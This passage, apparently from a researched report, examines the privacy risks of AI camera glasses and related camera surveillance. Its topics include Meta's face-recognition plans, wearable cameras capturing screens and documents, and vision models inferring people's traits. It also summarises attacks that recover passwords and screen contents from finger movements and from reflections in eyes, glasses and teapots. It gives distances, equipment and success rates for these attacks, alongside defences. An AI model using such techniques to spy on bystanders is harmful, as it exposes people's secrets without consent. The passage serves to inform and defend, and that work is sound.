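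By contrast, WIRED found that NameTag's code would have the app crop, index and store the faces it failed to recognise, so that it could process them later, The Next Web reports. The "Connections" text suggests that the software may need these records to help a wearer remember someone from last night's party. Meta declined to say how long the app would keep them or whether it would ever send them to Meta's servers.

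The effect of this limit also depends on whom Meta counts as someone the wearer knows. If a public Instagram account is enough, the glasses could name many strangers. If the wearer must be connected to the person on a Meta platform, the glasses could still name a former partner or someone the wearer met once. The limit might therefore not protect domestic violence victims, whom a woman in the Seattle café study worried about.

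Always-on glasses could pick a victim out of a crowd when her former partner has not noticed her, though he needs no software to recognise her if he sees her. According to the Oman Observer, face recognition would be a key feature of Meta's planned "super sensing" glasses, which could remind a wearer of a task when a colleague came into view. Glasses that keep a record of the day could also log when and where the wearer passed each person they knew.

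Storing faceprints only on phones would avoid creating one large database that Meta or a government could search, but it would not mean that the people whose faceprints were stored had agreed. Meta could ask each friend for permission before adding them, and new acquaintances could agree when they met the wearer. The glasses could scan only when the wearer asked who was there, and delete every unmatched faceprint immediately. This would still give blind people most of the help they have asked for, while intruding much less on strangers' privacy.

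Strangers would still have to trust Meta to keep these limits, because they cannot inspect a wearer's phone and an update can change what the app does. Parts of NameTag were in Meta's app for about five months before WIRED reported on them.

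## What do the glasses pick up from screens, papers and surroundings?

The glasses may record a stranger's open laptop, the letter in her hand and the address on her parcel, even if no software identifies her face. The camera points wherever the wearer's head points, and people turn towards what they are reading and whoever they are talking to. Text on a screen, a form or a name badge is often legible from the camera's position.

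A phone usually stays in a pocket until its owner decides to photograph something, whereas glasses stay on the wearer's face through meetings, shopping trips and train journeys. A person with a phone can also check the screen and reframe the shot to leave out a colleague's monitor. Someone wearing glasses without a display cannot see where the edges of the picture are.

### How often screens and people appear

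Lifelogging studies give some idea of how much a body-worn camera records by accident. For *Privacy Behaviors of Lifeloggers using Wearable Cameras*, Hoyle, Templeman and colleagues (2014) had 36 students at Indiana University wear a smartphone around their necks for a week. An app took a photo every five minutes between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m., and the students reviewed their pictures each evening. The phones took 20,957 photos, and the researchers analysed 14,744 of them, all taken from Tuesday to Thursday.

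The researchers also checked about 1,000 photos by hand. A computer monitor appeared in 297 of 985 photos (30 percent), and people appeared in 519 of 1,015 (51 percent). Korayem, Templeman and colleagues (2016), in *Enhancing Lifelogging Privacy by Detecting Screens*, found monitors in 28.6 percent of 2,742 photos from the same study. They did not count phones, tablets or televisions, so the share of photos with any screen was probably higher.

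A photo that includes a screen does not always reveal private information. Only 49 of the roughly 780 photos with monitors showed Facebook, Gmail or Apple's Messages, the three applications that Korayem and colleagues tracked. Other programs can also display private material, and details such as account numbers may become visible only when someone zooms in.

The students were willing to share 92 percent of their photos with everyone, including the public. They were willing to share 87 percent of photos with a visible monitor, compared with 95 percent of those without one, but the presence of people made no difference. When they withheld a photo, their most common explanation was that they had no good reason to share it. The second most common was objects in the picture, at 31 percent, and these photos often contained monitors. They cited the people in the picture in 18 percent of cases, and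 concern about violating someone else's privacy in 4 percent.

Students also paused the camera about twice a day on average, mostly in bathrooms and in places that prohibited recording. About 5 percent of pauses were to avoid photographing someone nearby. Hoyle and colleagues conclude that wearers care about bystanders' privacy. Some probably do, but the students seem to have thought more about screens than about the people around them. In a 2015 follow-up analysis, the same team found that wearers also worried about the impression the photos gave of them.

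These students were not typical wearers of AI glasses. More than half studied computing or informatics, a sticker on the lanyard disclosed the camera, and the researchers had told them not to record in dormitories without consent. The phone hung at chest height, and 11 of the 36 students marked fewer than half of their photos as usable. *Logging You, Logging Me* (2017), which repeated the study with groups of lifeloggers, found no reluctance to share pictures of screens, although people again tried to protect strangers. So wearers may not reliably withhold pictures of screens, even though these are common.

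### What people hide in their own recordings

In a newer study, *EgoVeil*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked ten people to record their daily lives with Ray-Ban Meta AI glasses. The recordings came to about 6.1 hours of video, in one-minute clips. Each person then reviewed their own clips, marked anything they wanted to hide and explained why.

Participants chose what to hide based on the information it revealed. They left blank screens alone but hid screens showing emails, work or private conversations. They hid papers with names, home addresses, billing details or signatures, and one person hid a Wi-Fi router because its label showed the network's login details. They also hid identity badges and the labels on pill bottles. Participants usually wanted to hide only the revealing part of an object, such as its label.

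The participants often disagreed about what to hide. Three people hid the shipping labels on parcels, while two were happy to share unopened parcels. One participant hid a computer desktop because it showed favourite animated characters, and another hid their own shaking legs, which they considered a bad habit. If people differ this much about their own belongings, a wearer can hardly guess what a stranger would want to hide. Wang and Zhang did not ask the strangers in these videos what they would want hidden.

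### An office visit

Suppose a woman who has recently moved abroad visits an accounting firm. She is still learning the language, so she keeps a live AI session running on her glasses to translate signs and forms. As the receptionist shows her to a meeting room, the camera passes several things unrelated to translation.

| What is in view | What it could reveal | Whose secret it is |
|---|---|---|
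| An email on the receptionist's screen | A client's unpaid tax | The client's |
| A signed bill on a desk | A name, an address and a sum of money | The person named on the bill |
| A staff badge | An employee's full name | The employee's |
| A parcel under a desk | A home address | The employee who ordered it |
| A pill bottle by a keyboard | A medicine, and perhaps an illness | The employee who takes it |
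| The label on a Wi-Fi router | The network's password | The firm's |
| The receptionist unlocking his phone | His code | The receptionist's |

Distance, light and movement determine how much of this is legible in the video. Wang and Zhang's participants chose to hide each of these kinds of information, apart from the phone code.

These secrets all belong to people other than the visitor, some of whom are not in the building. The receptionist could turn the bill over if he noticed the camera, but the client named on it has to rely on him to do so. Asking everyone in the room for consent would still miss the client, who isn't there.

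### Codes and passwords typed on a phone

The receptionist's finger movements could reveal his code even if nobody can read his phone in the video. For *My Google Glass Sees Your Passwords!*, Yue, Ling and colleagues (2014) filmed people entering four-digit codes on an iPad. In 30 trials with Google Glass, their software recovered more than 90 percent of the codes. They give the distance as three metres in their summary but two metres in their description of the test. With a webcam, the success rate on the first guess fell to about 20 percent at four or five metres.

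This result is now mainly of historical interest. Google no longer sells Glass, and a tablet's number pad has large keys and only ten digits. Orenbach and Wool (2026) ran a much harder test in *Watch and Crack*, using Ray-Ban Meta glasses to film 16 people typing 8- to 16-character passwords on a phone about a metre away.

The software detected the right number of keystrokes in 77.8 percent of attempts. A correct count only makes it possible to produce a useful list of guesses, so this figure is not the share of passwords cracked. For the successful attempts, Orenbach and Wool estimated how long a computer would need to work through that list. Passwords people chose themselves, even those with 16 characters, would take hours to days. Random passwords of up to 13 characters would take less than an hour, but longer random ones would take centuries.

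These times assume ten billion guesses a second. An attacker could guess that fast only with a stolen copy of the data a service uses to check passwords, and only if the service had protected that data with a fast, relatively weak method. Guessing through an ordinary login page would be far slower.

The attack worked at up to 1.8 metres and was most reliable from the front. Its success rates against the two fastest typists were only 28 and 33 percent. The wearer filmed on purpose and tried to keep still, and the participants held their phones so that the screen and their fingers were visible. The experiment shows what a determined person could do, but not how often ordinary wearers record a usable video by accident.

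A privacy film over the screen does not help, because the software tracks finger movements. Orenbach and Wool recommend tilting the phone towards the body, or avoiding typed passwords by logging in with a fingerprint, face recognition or a passkey (a login stored on the device).

### What AI models infer from everyday videos

A vision-language model can also use ordinary details to guess facts that nobody wrote down. In *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues collected 508 everyday videos that 58 people in China had posted online. They asked models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba to infer seven things about whoever made each video, including age, income, occupation and place of residence. Sixty people did the same task for ten videos each. Both models and people could answer "unknown".

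The table compares the human guesses with those of two of the models. Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max received the full videos, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received a selection of frames. Each cell gives the share of correct answers, with the share of "unknown" responses in brackets.

| | People | Qwen-VL-Max | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 56% (0%) | 50% (19%) | 73% (34%) |
| Income group | 23% (0%) | 18% (26%) | 58% (71%) |
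| Place of residence | 31% (33%) | 37% (26%) | 31% (65%) |
| Occupation | 30% (0%) | 35% (24%) | 68% (57%) |

These figures support a more modest conclusion than Zhang and colleagues' description of the models' abilities as "superhuman". When Gemini named an occupation, it was right more than twice as often as people were. But it gave no answer for 57 percent of the videos, so it was right for only about 29 percent of all the videos, almost the same as people. The case is stronger for place of residence, which Qwen-VL-Max got right for about 28 percent of all the videos, compared with about 21 percent for people.

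A company could profile thousands of people even with a model that often declines to answer, by ignoring the videos that got no answer. But the answers may be wrong. When given selected frames, Gemini answered the question about marital status for about one video in ten, and nearly two thirds of those answers were wrong.

In a test of another Alibaba model, single images worked about as well as full videos for inferring place of residence. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one clear frame with a sign, other text or a landmark can be enough. Inferring occupation depended more on what happened over time. In one case, a model inferred that the person filming was an engineer because the video showed a shopping mall's air-conditioning system. In another, it inferred that someone was single partly because no companion appeared.

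The models' explanations were also sometimes unreliable. Some listed mobile phones as important evidence, although the presence of phones tended to make the guesses worse. This would make it hard for a person to learn from the explanations which object had revealed information about them.

These results concern the people who made the videos, not bystanders, and only 23 percent of the videos were filmed from a first-person view. *EgoPrivacy* (2025) does use first-person video, and found that widely available models could extract private information about the wearer without special training. The models focused particularly on the wearer's hands. A bystander who crosses the picture for two seconds probably gives a model much less information than someone who films their own life. The models in Zhang and colleagues' study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may perform differently.

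### When a model reads every frame

One minute of video from the glasses contains about 1,800 frames. Someone who watches it once will mostly follow the main action and may miss a letter at the edge of the picture. Wang and Zhang's participants examined about 56 selected frames from each minute and then watched the whole clip, yet some still missed things they wanted to hide and had to go back.

A model that processes every frame could use a legible detail that a viewer overlooked. But developers do not always give a model every frame. Zhang and colleagues used 15 frames per video in some of their tests. Choosing frames that showed new kinds of objects revealed more than choosing them at random, so a small selection can still expose a lot.

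A model can also combine details from different frames. *MultiPriv* (2025) tested more than 50 vision-language models on nine tasks involving 36 kinds of private information. It found that the risk came mainly from models reasoning about details and linking them across images, rather than from recognising each detail. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) cites earlier research in which combining several images produced more detailed personal profiles.

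In the accounting office, the glasses might record the badge, the parcel and the pill bottle several seconds apart. If all three belonged to the same employee, together they would connect a name with a home address and a medicine. A model could also attach the wrong address to that name, for example if the parcel belonged to the person at the next desk.

Wang and colleagues point out that AI glasses move the privacy risk from a later review of the footage to the moment of recording. With an ordinary video, the employee might have time to ask the visitor to delete it before anyone looks closely. With AI glasses, a model could already have produced a description by then, and deleting the video would not necessarily delete the description. The proposal to keep only metadata from Meta's "super sensing" prototype could likewise leave a description in place after the footage is gone.

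## What have researchers read in reflections through telescopes and cameras?

A camera can record a screen that faces away from it if something shiny nearby reflects the screen. In the accounting office, the visitor's camera had a direct view of the receptionist's monitor. If the monitor had faced the other way, the camera might still have recorded its reflection in the receptionist's eyeglasses or in a teapot on his desk. A reflection is compromising if it reveals information that the information's owner meant to keep private.

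Between 2004 and 2013, researchers looked for such reflections with telescopes, studio cameras and camcorders. None of the studies described here used AI glasses. A lens that fits in an eyeglass frame is far smaller than a telescope's, so the distances in these experiments do not apply to glasses. But the same optics apply to every camera, and they determine which surfaces are a privacy concern.

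### Why a teapot reflects the whole room

A flat mirror shows things at full size, with the image as far behind the glass as the object is in front of it. But it shows a particular screen only to someone at the right angle.

A surface that bulges outwards, such as the side of a teapot, reflects light from many parts of the room towards the same camera, because each patch of it faces a slightly different direction. The observer no longer needs to find one exact spot. But the picture is smaller, because the whole room has to fit on the side of the pot, and a tighter curve shrinks it further.

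Michael Backes, a computer scientist at Saarland University in Germany, got the idea of spying on screens through their reflections while walking past his students' office, according to Scientific American's *How Hackers Can Steal Secrets from Reflections*. He noticed a small blue-white patch on a student's teapot and realised it was the reflection of a computer screen. The next day he bought an ordinary backyard telescope.

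### The eye as a mirror

The eye is also a curved mirror. Its clear front surface, the cornea, is very smooth and covered with a thin film of tears. The image of the surroundings on this surface is called a corneal reflection. Nishino and Nayar explain this in *Corneal Imaging System* (2006), having first presented the work in *The World in an Eye* (2004).

Adult corneas are all much the same shape. Near the centre, the average cornea curves like a ball with a radius of 7.8 millimetres. Software can use this shape to work out which way the eye is pointing and unwrap the distorted reflection into a wide view of the surroundings.

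Nishino and Nayar took close-up pictures of eyes with a six-megapixel camera. One unwrapped reflection showed a building with wide stairs. Others showed that a person was looking at the CNN logo on a web page, facing someone who was smiling at him, or aiming at the yellow ball in a game of pool. From a picture of both eyes, they could also reconstruct the outline of a box the person was looking at.

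At every camera angle modelled, the reflection covered a wider area than the eye could see, so a photo of someone's eye can include things that person has not noticed. The reflection is also sharpest close to the direction of the person's gaze, so whatever they are looking at tends to be clearest.

The pictures were coarse, and the colour and texture of the iris showed through the reflection. Nishino and Nayar had in mind uses such as teaching robots by watching a person's eyes, studying emotions and lighting computer graphics realistically. They mentioned surveillance, but were not trying to uncover private information.

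### Three limits: size, diffraction and time

Reading text in a reflection is harder than recognising a building. *Compromising Reflections* (Backes, Dürmuth and Unruh, 2008) explains that the reflected image is small and looks smaller still from far away, so the camera needs strong magnification.

Magnification only helps up to a point because of diffraction, the slight spreading of light as it passes through an opening. Diffraction turns each point of the scene into a small smudge, and when two smudges overlap too much the camera records them as one. A wider opening spreads the light less. Rayleigh's criterion gives the threshold at which a telescope can separate two points:

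α ≥ 1.22 λ / D

Here α is the angle between the two points as seen from the telescope, in radians, λ is the wavelength of the light, and D is the diameter of the telescope's main lens or mirror, known as its aperture. For a reflected screen, Backes and colleagues turn this into a minimum aperture:

D ≥ 1.22 λ n d / u

In this version, n is the number of pixels the observer wants to distinguish across the screen, d is the distance to the reflection, and u is the apparent width of the reflected screen. The observer needs a wider telescope if the reflection is further away or smaller, or to see finer detail.

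Backes and colleagues calculated the smallest aperture that could capture every pixel of a screen that is 30 centimetres wide, 1,024 pixels across and half a metre from the reflecting surface. The table gives their examples.

| Reflecting surface | Distance to the camera | Smallest aperture |
|---|---|---|
| Teapot | 5 m | 16.6 cm |
| Teapot | 10 m | 33.2 cm |
| Human eye | 2 m | 62 cm |
| Human eye | 5 m | 155 cm |
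| Human eye | 10 m | 310 cm |

A keen amateur astronomer might own a telescope wide enough to capture the screen's reflection in the teapot at full resolution from 10 metres away. For the reflection in an eye, the telescope would have to be more than three metres across, which is too large to hide outside an office. Large letters remain legible at much lower resolution, so a smaller telescope would be enough to read them.

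The remaining limit is exposure time, the time the camera spends collecting light. A reflection is dim, and magnifying it spreads the light more thinly, so the exposure needed grows with the square of the magnification. It falls with the square of the aperture. A long exposure works for a still object such as a teapot, but an eye moves constantly, and its movement blurs a picture after as little as a tenth of a second.

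### What a telescope could read in an office

In 2008, Backes and colleagues simulated an office where a worker has turned the screen away from the window for privacy. They placed shiny objects beside a 15-inch laptop and photographed the objects through telescopes. Their cheaper equipment cost less than $1,500 in total.

With a 20-centimetre telescope, the researchers could read 18-point text reflected in a teapot from 10 metres away. From 5 metres, they could read 12-point text, a normal size for a letter or report. The telescope was narrower than the 33.2 centimetres in the table, but 18-point letters can be read without resolving every pixel.

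Eyeglasses also worked well because their lenses curve gently and produce a larger image than an eye does. The researchers photographed two people wearing their own glasses from 5 metres away and could read 18-point text reflected in both pairs, even though both had anti-reflective coatings. An empty wine glass also gave a legible reflection, while a plastic bottle distorted parts of the text. The reflection in a spoon was readable on one side of the spoon and almost readable on the other.

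Paper is harder to read this way because it gives off no light of its own. But when a printed page lay right beside the teapot under a desk lamp, the camera captured legible 10-point text from 5 metres. A letter outside the camera's direct view may therefore still be readable if it lies close to something shiny.

Reflections in eyes were much less clear. One photographed from 3.5 metres with a one-second exposure was badly blurred because the camera could not collect enough light before the eye moved. Close-up photos of an eye showed sharp text, so the cornea did not cause the blur.

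The researchers read 18-point text reflected in a teapot from 30 metres away, using a 60-centimetre telescope that cost about $27,500 second-hand. With cheaper equipment, they could still make out business charts from 40 metres, the distance between two buildings on their campus. Even a picture too poor to read may be enough to recognise which program or web page is open, or to compare the bars in a sales chart.

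The researchers worked in favourable conditions. They chose the objects, put them near the screen and displayed text in various sizes, mostly large. They took most of the pictures indoors because warm air leaking through badly insulated windows blurred the view on cold days. But shiny objects are not rare. One of the researchers counted five curved ones in his own office, including a muesli container and the glass front of a wall clock.

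### Reading a screen in someone's eye

A worker can put away a reflective teapot, but their eyes will still reflect the screen. In *Tempest in a Teapot* (2009), Backes, Chen and colleagues therefore returned to reflections in the eye, using a slightly wider telescope and a much more sensitive astronomy camera. The telescope cost $1,500 and the camera $6,000, according to Scientific American.

The better equipment alone made 72-point text legible when reflected in an eye 10 metres away. The team then used deconvolution, which estimates how the camera has smeared a single point of light and reverses that smearing across the whole picture. This reduced the smallest legible size to 36 points. In 2008 the group could read only 150-point text reflected in an eye, from 4 metres.

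Deconvolution can undo blur from movement or poor focus, but it can do little about diffraction because the fine detail never reaches the camera. Backes and colleagues concluded that their results were already close to the physical optimum for a telescope of that width, so an attacker who wanted to read smaller text would mainly need a wider telescope. However, they noted that software can sometimes do a little better than Rayleigh's criterion suggests if it is designed to use the knowledge that the image contains text.

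Headings and presentation slides may use 36-point type, but most emails use type a third of that size. Focusing was extremely difficult because at 10 metres only a zone about 2.5 millimetres deep was sharp. The best pictures also depended on a bright light that the person would have noticed. The experiment showed that large text can be read from its reflection in an eye at a distance, but a secret observer would have found this much harder to repeat.

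The same study looked at diffuse reflections, the faint glow that a screen casts on a matt surface such as a wall or a shirt. A matt surface mixes light from every part of the screen, which leaves almost no visible picture. The team displayed white letters 10 centimetres high, one at a time, on a screen 25 centimetres from a white wall. Software recovered a recognisable C, but an A and a B were barely readable.

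Even this worked only with a privacy filter on the screen. These filters send a display's light straight ahead so that people at the side can't read it, and this also makes the glow on the wall less jumbled. Calculations suggested that without the filter, nothing could be recovered once the wall was more than 6 centimetres away. People worried about reflections can reasonably ignore walls and clothes.

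### Typing reflected in sunglasses

By 2011 many people were typing on touchscreen phones in public, and cheap cameras had improved. *iSpy* (Raguram, White and colleagues, 2011) tested whether software could work out what someone was typing from a reflection in their sunglasses, using camcorders that cost between $90 and about $1,000 and no telescope.

The text on the reflected phone was far too small to read, but each time a person tapped a letter on an iPhone, an enlarged copy popped up above the key. The software looked for these pop-ups, then used a dictionary and the frequency of English words to correct its guesses, much as a phone corrects typing mistakes.

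Ten people typed 39 sentences on an iPhone. The camera filmed 16 of them as reflections and the other 23 directly, for example over the person's shoulder. The researchers graded the results with METEOR, a measure developed for machine translation, on which 1 is perfect, 0.7 is good and 0.5 is understandable. The reflected sentences scored 0.77 overall, and the directly filmed ones scored 0.89. Six of the 16 reflected sentences were perfect, and none scored below 0.5.

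The term "understandable" overstates the quality of some of these results. The software turned "i can levitate birds" into "i can hesitate birds", which scored 0.54 even though the key word was wrong. A single mistake mattered less in longer sentences, such as one where the only error was a missing "is".

A dictionary is little help in reading a good password, so the researchers also tested the software without one. It recovered about 65 percent of the typed words exactly from reflections. The test did not include random passwords, but the result suggests that the software would have recovered many of them, or come close enough to make guessing easier.

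Filming distances ranged from about 1.2 metres outdoors to more than 4 metres indoors. With a digital SLR, the software could work with reflections from up to 12 metres away, according to Help Net Security's *Mobile screen-spy software recreates passwords*. It failed when the image of the phone was too blurred to track and did not work on devices without the pop-ups, such as tablets.

In *Seeing Double*, Xu and colleagues (2013) tracked the typist's fingertips, so they no longer needed the pop-ups that the earlier study had relied on. Orenbach and Wool later also relied on finger movements when they used Ray-Ban Meta glasses to film people typing passwords. Xu and colleagues also used reflections in the typist's eye and repeated reflections, where one shiny surface reflects another, which can reveal a phone that is around a corner from the camera.

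Backes's group needed a large telescope to make the letters legible. The typing studies looked for a finger or a pop-up instead. Either is bigger than a letter on the screen, and a video gives many chances to see it, so an ordinary camera could be enough.

### Faces in the eyes of a portrait

Reflections can also show people. For *Identifiable Images of Bystanders Extracted from Corneal Reflections*, Jenkins and Kerr (2013) took passport-style portraits of eight volunteers and zoomed in on their eyes. During each shot, three other volunteers, the photographer and Jenkins stood outside the frame, in an arc about a metre from the sitter, whose eyes reflected them.

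Jenkins and Kerr photographed faces reflected in sitters' eyes. "The pupil of the eye is like a black mirror," Jenkins said in the University of York's *Researchers point to digital gains in human recognition* (2013). They used a 39-megapixel studio camera about a metre from the sitter, but a reflected face had only 322 pixels on average, compared with about 12 million for the sitter's face.

The researchers then paired each reflected face with an ordinary photo and asked viewers whether both showed the same person. Half the photos did, and the other half showed the most similar-looking student in a group of 108, so viewers could not rely on hair colour or build. Guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time. Sixteen people who did not know the faces were right in 71 percent of their judgements, and 16 classmates of the volunteers in 84 percent.

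A peer reviewer of the study had recognised Jenkins in a reflection, so the researchers ran a second, more realistic test. They showed six reflected faces to ten people who had known Jenkins for 18 years on average. Nine named him correctly. The participants put a name to an unfamiliar face 10 percent of the time.

Strangers were wrong in nearly three judgements out of ten, even with a photo to compare, which makes them unreliable witnesses. But a former partner or a colleague could well recognise someone from a few hundred pixels, without any software. That person may be someone the bystander is hiding from, as the foster parent and the social services worker in the Seattle café study feared.

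The conditions were far better than in a typical snapshot. The sitter faced the camera, the eyes were in focus, and the researchers lit the bystanders with flash lamps. Jenkins and Kerr hoped the method would help police identify kidnappers and child abusers who photograph their victims. They also expected phones with more than 39 megapixels to become common, but argued that finding a viewer who knows the face may matter more than a better picture.

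### A stalking case in Japan

In 2009 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge who studies how screens leak information, told Scientific American that as far as he knew nobody had been caught stealing data through such leaks. To read a reflected screen, someone has to be nearby while its owner is using it. Most criminals have little reason to use a telescope when an email with malicious software can reach millions of people at once.

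The best-known report of real harm involved reflections in a young pop singer's eyes, in photos she had posted herself. On 17 September 2019, Tokyo police arrested a 26-year-old man on suspicion of molesting and injuring her. According to Euronews' *Stalker studied pop idol's pupil images to find her location, police say* (2019), the public broadcaster NHK and other Japanese media reported that he had found the railway station she used by studying the reflections.

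He told police that he had enlarged a selfie and matched the station reflected in it to Google Street View, according to a BBC report in RNZ's *Selfie warning* (2019). He then waited at the station and followed her home. He also said he had worked out which floor she lived on by studying the curtains and daylight in videos from her apartment.

In 2020 the Tokyo District Court sentenced him to 30 months in prison, according to the South China Morning Post's *Japanese sex pest jailed for stalking pop idol*. Prosecutors had asked for five years. He did not contest the facts in court.

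The conviction is stronger evidence that he attacked her than that he used the reflection to find her. Media reports attributed the account of the reflection to what he told police, and a police official declined to discuss the details with reporters. He also had other clues and eventually followed her on foot. The account is still plausible, because Nishino and Nayar had shown years earlier that a building reflected in an eye could be recognisable, and a station is easier to recognise than text is to read.

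Unlike the singer, who could choose which photos to post, a bystander has no say in whether a stranger posts a recording. The same clue could be in the background of a picture the bystander has never seen.

### Defences

According to Backes and colleagues, curtains or blinds stop this kind of spying in many cases, but keeping windows covered all the time is impractical. Someone may open the blinds because they don't know the risk or want to enjoy a nice day. Removing shiny objects helps somewhat, but the worker's glasses and eyes can still reflect the screen. An organisation that controls the land around its building can also stop observers from setting up a telescope there, but this doesn't help if there are other buildings nearby.

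At the conference where the group presented its 2008 results, some people suggested putting a polarising film on the window. Flat screens emit polarised light, in which the waves vibrate in one direction, and a film turned the right way should block it. In the group's 2009 tests, the film blocked most of the light, but a longer exposure recovered the picture. Metal objects also changed the polarisation, so their reflections passed through the film.

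The researchers proposed a different window filter that would block only the narrow bands of colour that certain LED-lit monitors produce and let most daylight through. An off-the-shelf version blocked 88 percent of one monitor's red light. Filters made to match all of a monitor's colours were too expensive to order in small numbers. Privacy filters on the screen itself are a poor defence against this kind of spying because they make the reflection in the user's eyes brighter.

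For phones, Raguram and colleagues suggested dimming the screen, turning off the pop-up letters and wearing sunglasses with an anti-reflective coating. They did not test the coating, and it may not be enough, since a telescope in the 2008 experiments could still capture a laptop screen reflected in coated eyeglasses. A coating may work better against a cheap camcorder, which cannot film typing with exposures of a second or more. Turning off the pop-ups would have defeated the 2011 software, but not the later methods that track the fingers.

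Most of the office defences are meant to stop an observer who is outside. Curtains and window filters don't block a camera that a visitor wears into the room. The receptionist would have to notice the camera and then dim his screen, turn away or stop working until the visitor left.

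## Have video calls and AI models made reflections easier to read?

Reading a screen from its reflection used to require being nearby, often with a telescope. On a video call, people send video of their own faces to everyone in the meeting, so a person in another country can study the reflections. AI models can also suggest what a blurred reflection shows.

Four recent studies suggest that it has become easier to tell from reflections roughly what is in front of someone, or which of a few known programs they have open. Ordinary text is still very hard to read from reflections.

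### Letters in a caller's glasses

During a video call, light from the screen reflects off the caller's eyeglasses into the webcam. Another participant can record the call and examine the reflection later. In *Private Eye*, Long, Yan and colleagues (2023) measured how much text this could reveal.

In the laboratory, a person wearing glasses sat 40 centimetres from a laptop that displayed one capital letter at a time. The researchers recorded the reflections over Zoom with the laptop's 720p webcam, whose picture is 720 pixels high. They enhanced the recordings with software and showed the results to online workers, who could make up to three guesses for each letter. When the reflections came from a pair of prescription glasses, the workers recognised more than 75 percent of letters that were 10 millimetres high on the screen.

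Ten millimetres is very large for text on a screen. It corresponds to 56-point type on the laptop in the study, while capitals in the main text of a typical popular website were about 2 millimetres high. The researchers had also turned the screen to full brightness and chosen the room lighting that gave the best reflections.

The main limit is how many pixels the reflected letter covers. In an early test at 30 centimetres, the reflection of an 80-millimetre letter was 40 pixels tall, and that of a 10-millimetre letter was five. The pixel height rises in proportion to the letter's height and the camera's resolution, and it falls as the glasses move away from the screen.

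The shape of the lens also matters. The prescription glasses gave more readable reflections than a pair designed to block blue light, even though the blue-light pair reflected more light. The prescription lenses had flatter fronts, which made the reflection larger. Stronger prescriptions often have flatter fronts, so people with poor eyesight may reveal more.

### Why the viewing angle works like a switch

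More distance or worse lighting usually makes a reflection gradually harder to read, but turning the head can remove it completely. A smooth lens reflects light at the same angle at which it arrives, so each patch of the lens sends the webcam light from only one direction. If the caller turns far enough, the patch that reflected the screen reflects a wall or window instead, and even a sharper camera could not capture the text.

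Long and colleagues measured how far the head could turn before the screen's reflection went out of view. With the prescription glasses, some part of the screen stayed visible up to 17 degrees to either side and 13 degrees up or down, but its centre disappeared beyond 8 degrees sideways and 5 degrees vertically. The blue-light glasses, which were more curved, allowed larger turns but made the reflected letters smaller.

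Video calls suit this kind of spying because the webcam usually sits at the top of the screen. Someone looking at the screen roughly faces the camera, which keeps the angle within range much of the time.

### Results outside the laboratory

Long and colleagues also tested 20 people in their usual rooms, with their own computers and glasses. The participants displayed news headlines in six sizes and behaved as they would on a call. A researcher who had not seen the headlines tried to read them from the reflections.

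The largest text had capitals about 60 millimetres high on the laboratory laptop. In video saved on the participants' own computers, the researcher could read at least some words at this size for 14 of the 20 people. That number fell to three at 10 millimetres and to zero at 7.4 millimetres. In the recordings made over Zoom, only one person's 10-millimetre headline was partly legible.

Six participants' reflections contained no readable text of any size. Two of them sat at the wrong angle, and the lighting was too poor for the other four. The participants also moved more than the person in the laboratory, and their lenses were less flat on average. The home test is a better guide to the risk on an ordinary call than the 75 percent figure, which comes from near-ideal conditions.

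The researchers predicted that 4K webcams would make most headings on popular websites legible in reflections. They calculated this from the size of the reflection and did not test callers who had 4K webcams. A 4K picture has three times as many rows of pixels as a 720p picture, so a letter a third as tall would span the same number of rows. The call might not preserve this extra detail, because Zoom often reduced the picture to 360p when a participant's connection was slow.

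### Why choosing from a list is easier than reading

A viewer can recognise a web page from its reflection without reading the text. Ten of the 20 participants each opened 25 home pages from a list of the 100 most popular websites, and a researcher tried to match each reflection to a site on the list. Random guessing would have been right about 1 percent of the time. The researcher was right 94 percent of the time at best, but identified none of the sites for two of the ten participants.

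One participant's headlines were unreadable, but 56 percent of the websites could still be recognised. Pages with large blocks of contrasting colour were the easiest to recognise, and mostly white pages with little on them were the hardest.

This is closed-set recognition, in which the viewer knows every possible answer in advance and only has to pick the best match. The viewer needs just enough detail to rule out the other 99 pages. If only one of the 100 has a dark background and a wide red banner, a red smear on a dark patch is enough to identify it.

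Reading text means choosing between far more possibilities. A random password of eight lower-case letters has about 209 billion (26⁸) possible combinations. A few blurred patches of colour might be enough to tell 100 web pages apart, but not billions of passwords that all look like a short grey line. Real sentences are easier to guess than random letters because some words are more likely than others, but the reader still needs to make out parts of the words.

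Closed-set tests can also make a method look more useful than it would be in practice. In the website test, the right answer was always on the list of 100 pages. A real caller could have any page open, including a private document that nobody else has seen. If the page isn't on the list, someone who assumes it is will pick a wrong answer, perhaps with confidence.

### Naming a program from light on the face

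Even when callers don't wear glasses, their skin reflects light from their screens. *Turn Your Face Into An Attack Surface* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes FaceTell, a system that uses this light to work out which program a caller has open.

Like a matt wall, a face shows no clear picture of the screen, but each part of the face receives more light from the part of the screen nearest to it. When the screen was half red and half blue, one side of the face looked slightly redder and the other slightly bluer. When the researchers shrank the coloured image to less than about a sixteenth of the screen, its effect on the face was no longer statistically significant. The light on a face can therefore reveal the general layout of a program, but it is far too coarse to reveal words.

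To test FaceTell, 24 students made video calls from 13 rooms and used 28 common programs and types of website for a minute each. After training on part of the footage, the software identified what was open in the rest with an average accuracy of 99.32 percent. Random guessing would be right less than 4 percent of the time.

The figure probably overstates how well FaceTell would work on a stranger. The training and test pictures appear to come from recordings of the same 24 people, so the software had already learned from their faces, rooms and laptops. The software also corrected isolated answers that did not fit the ones around them, because Huang and colleagues assumed that people rarely switch programs. That assumption suited the test, in which everyone used each program for a full minute. Without the correction, accuracy was 84 to 92 percent, depending on the category of program.

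FaceTell also failed in some common situations, with accuracy dropping to 15 percent when a second screen lit the person's face, 14 percent outdoors in the shade, and 18 percent when Zoom's skin-smoothing filter was on. In a test with one person, accuracy stayed above 96 percent at distances of up to a metre, then fell to 75 percent at 1.2 metres and 26 percent at 1.5 metres. FaceTell could not identify YouTube by name, because it was not on its list, but classified it as multimedia software 83 percent of the time.

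Knowing which program is open reveals much less than reading its contents, but it can still be embarrassing or harmful, for instance if a manager learns that an employee was shopping during a meeting. Long and colleagues surveyed 60 people about reflections in glasses, and 87 percent thought that website recognition needed to be addressed, compared with 77 percent for text. Callers can reduce both risks by shining a lamp on their face, which weakens the reflection of the screen, or by using software that blurs the glasses or smooths the skin before the video leaves the computer.

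### A room rebuilt from someone's eyes

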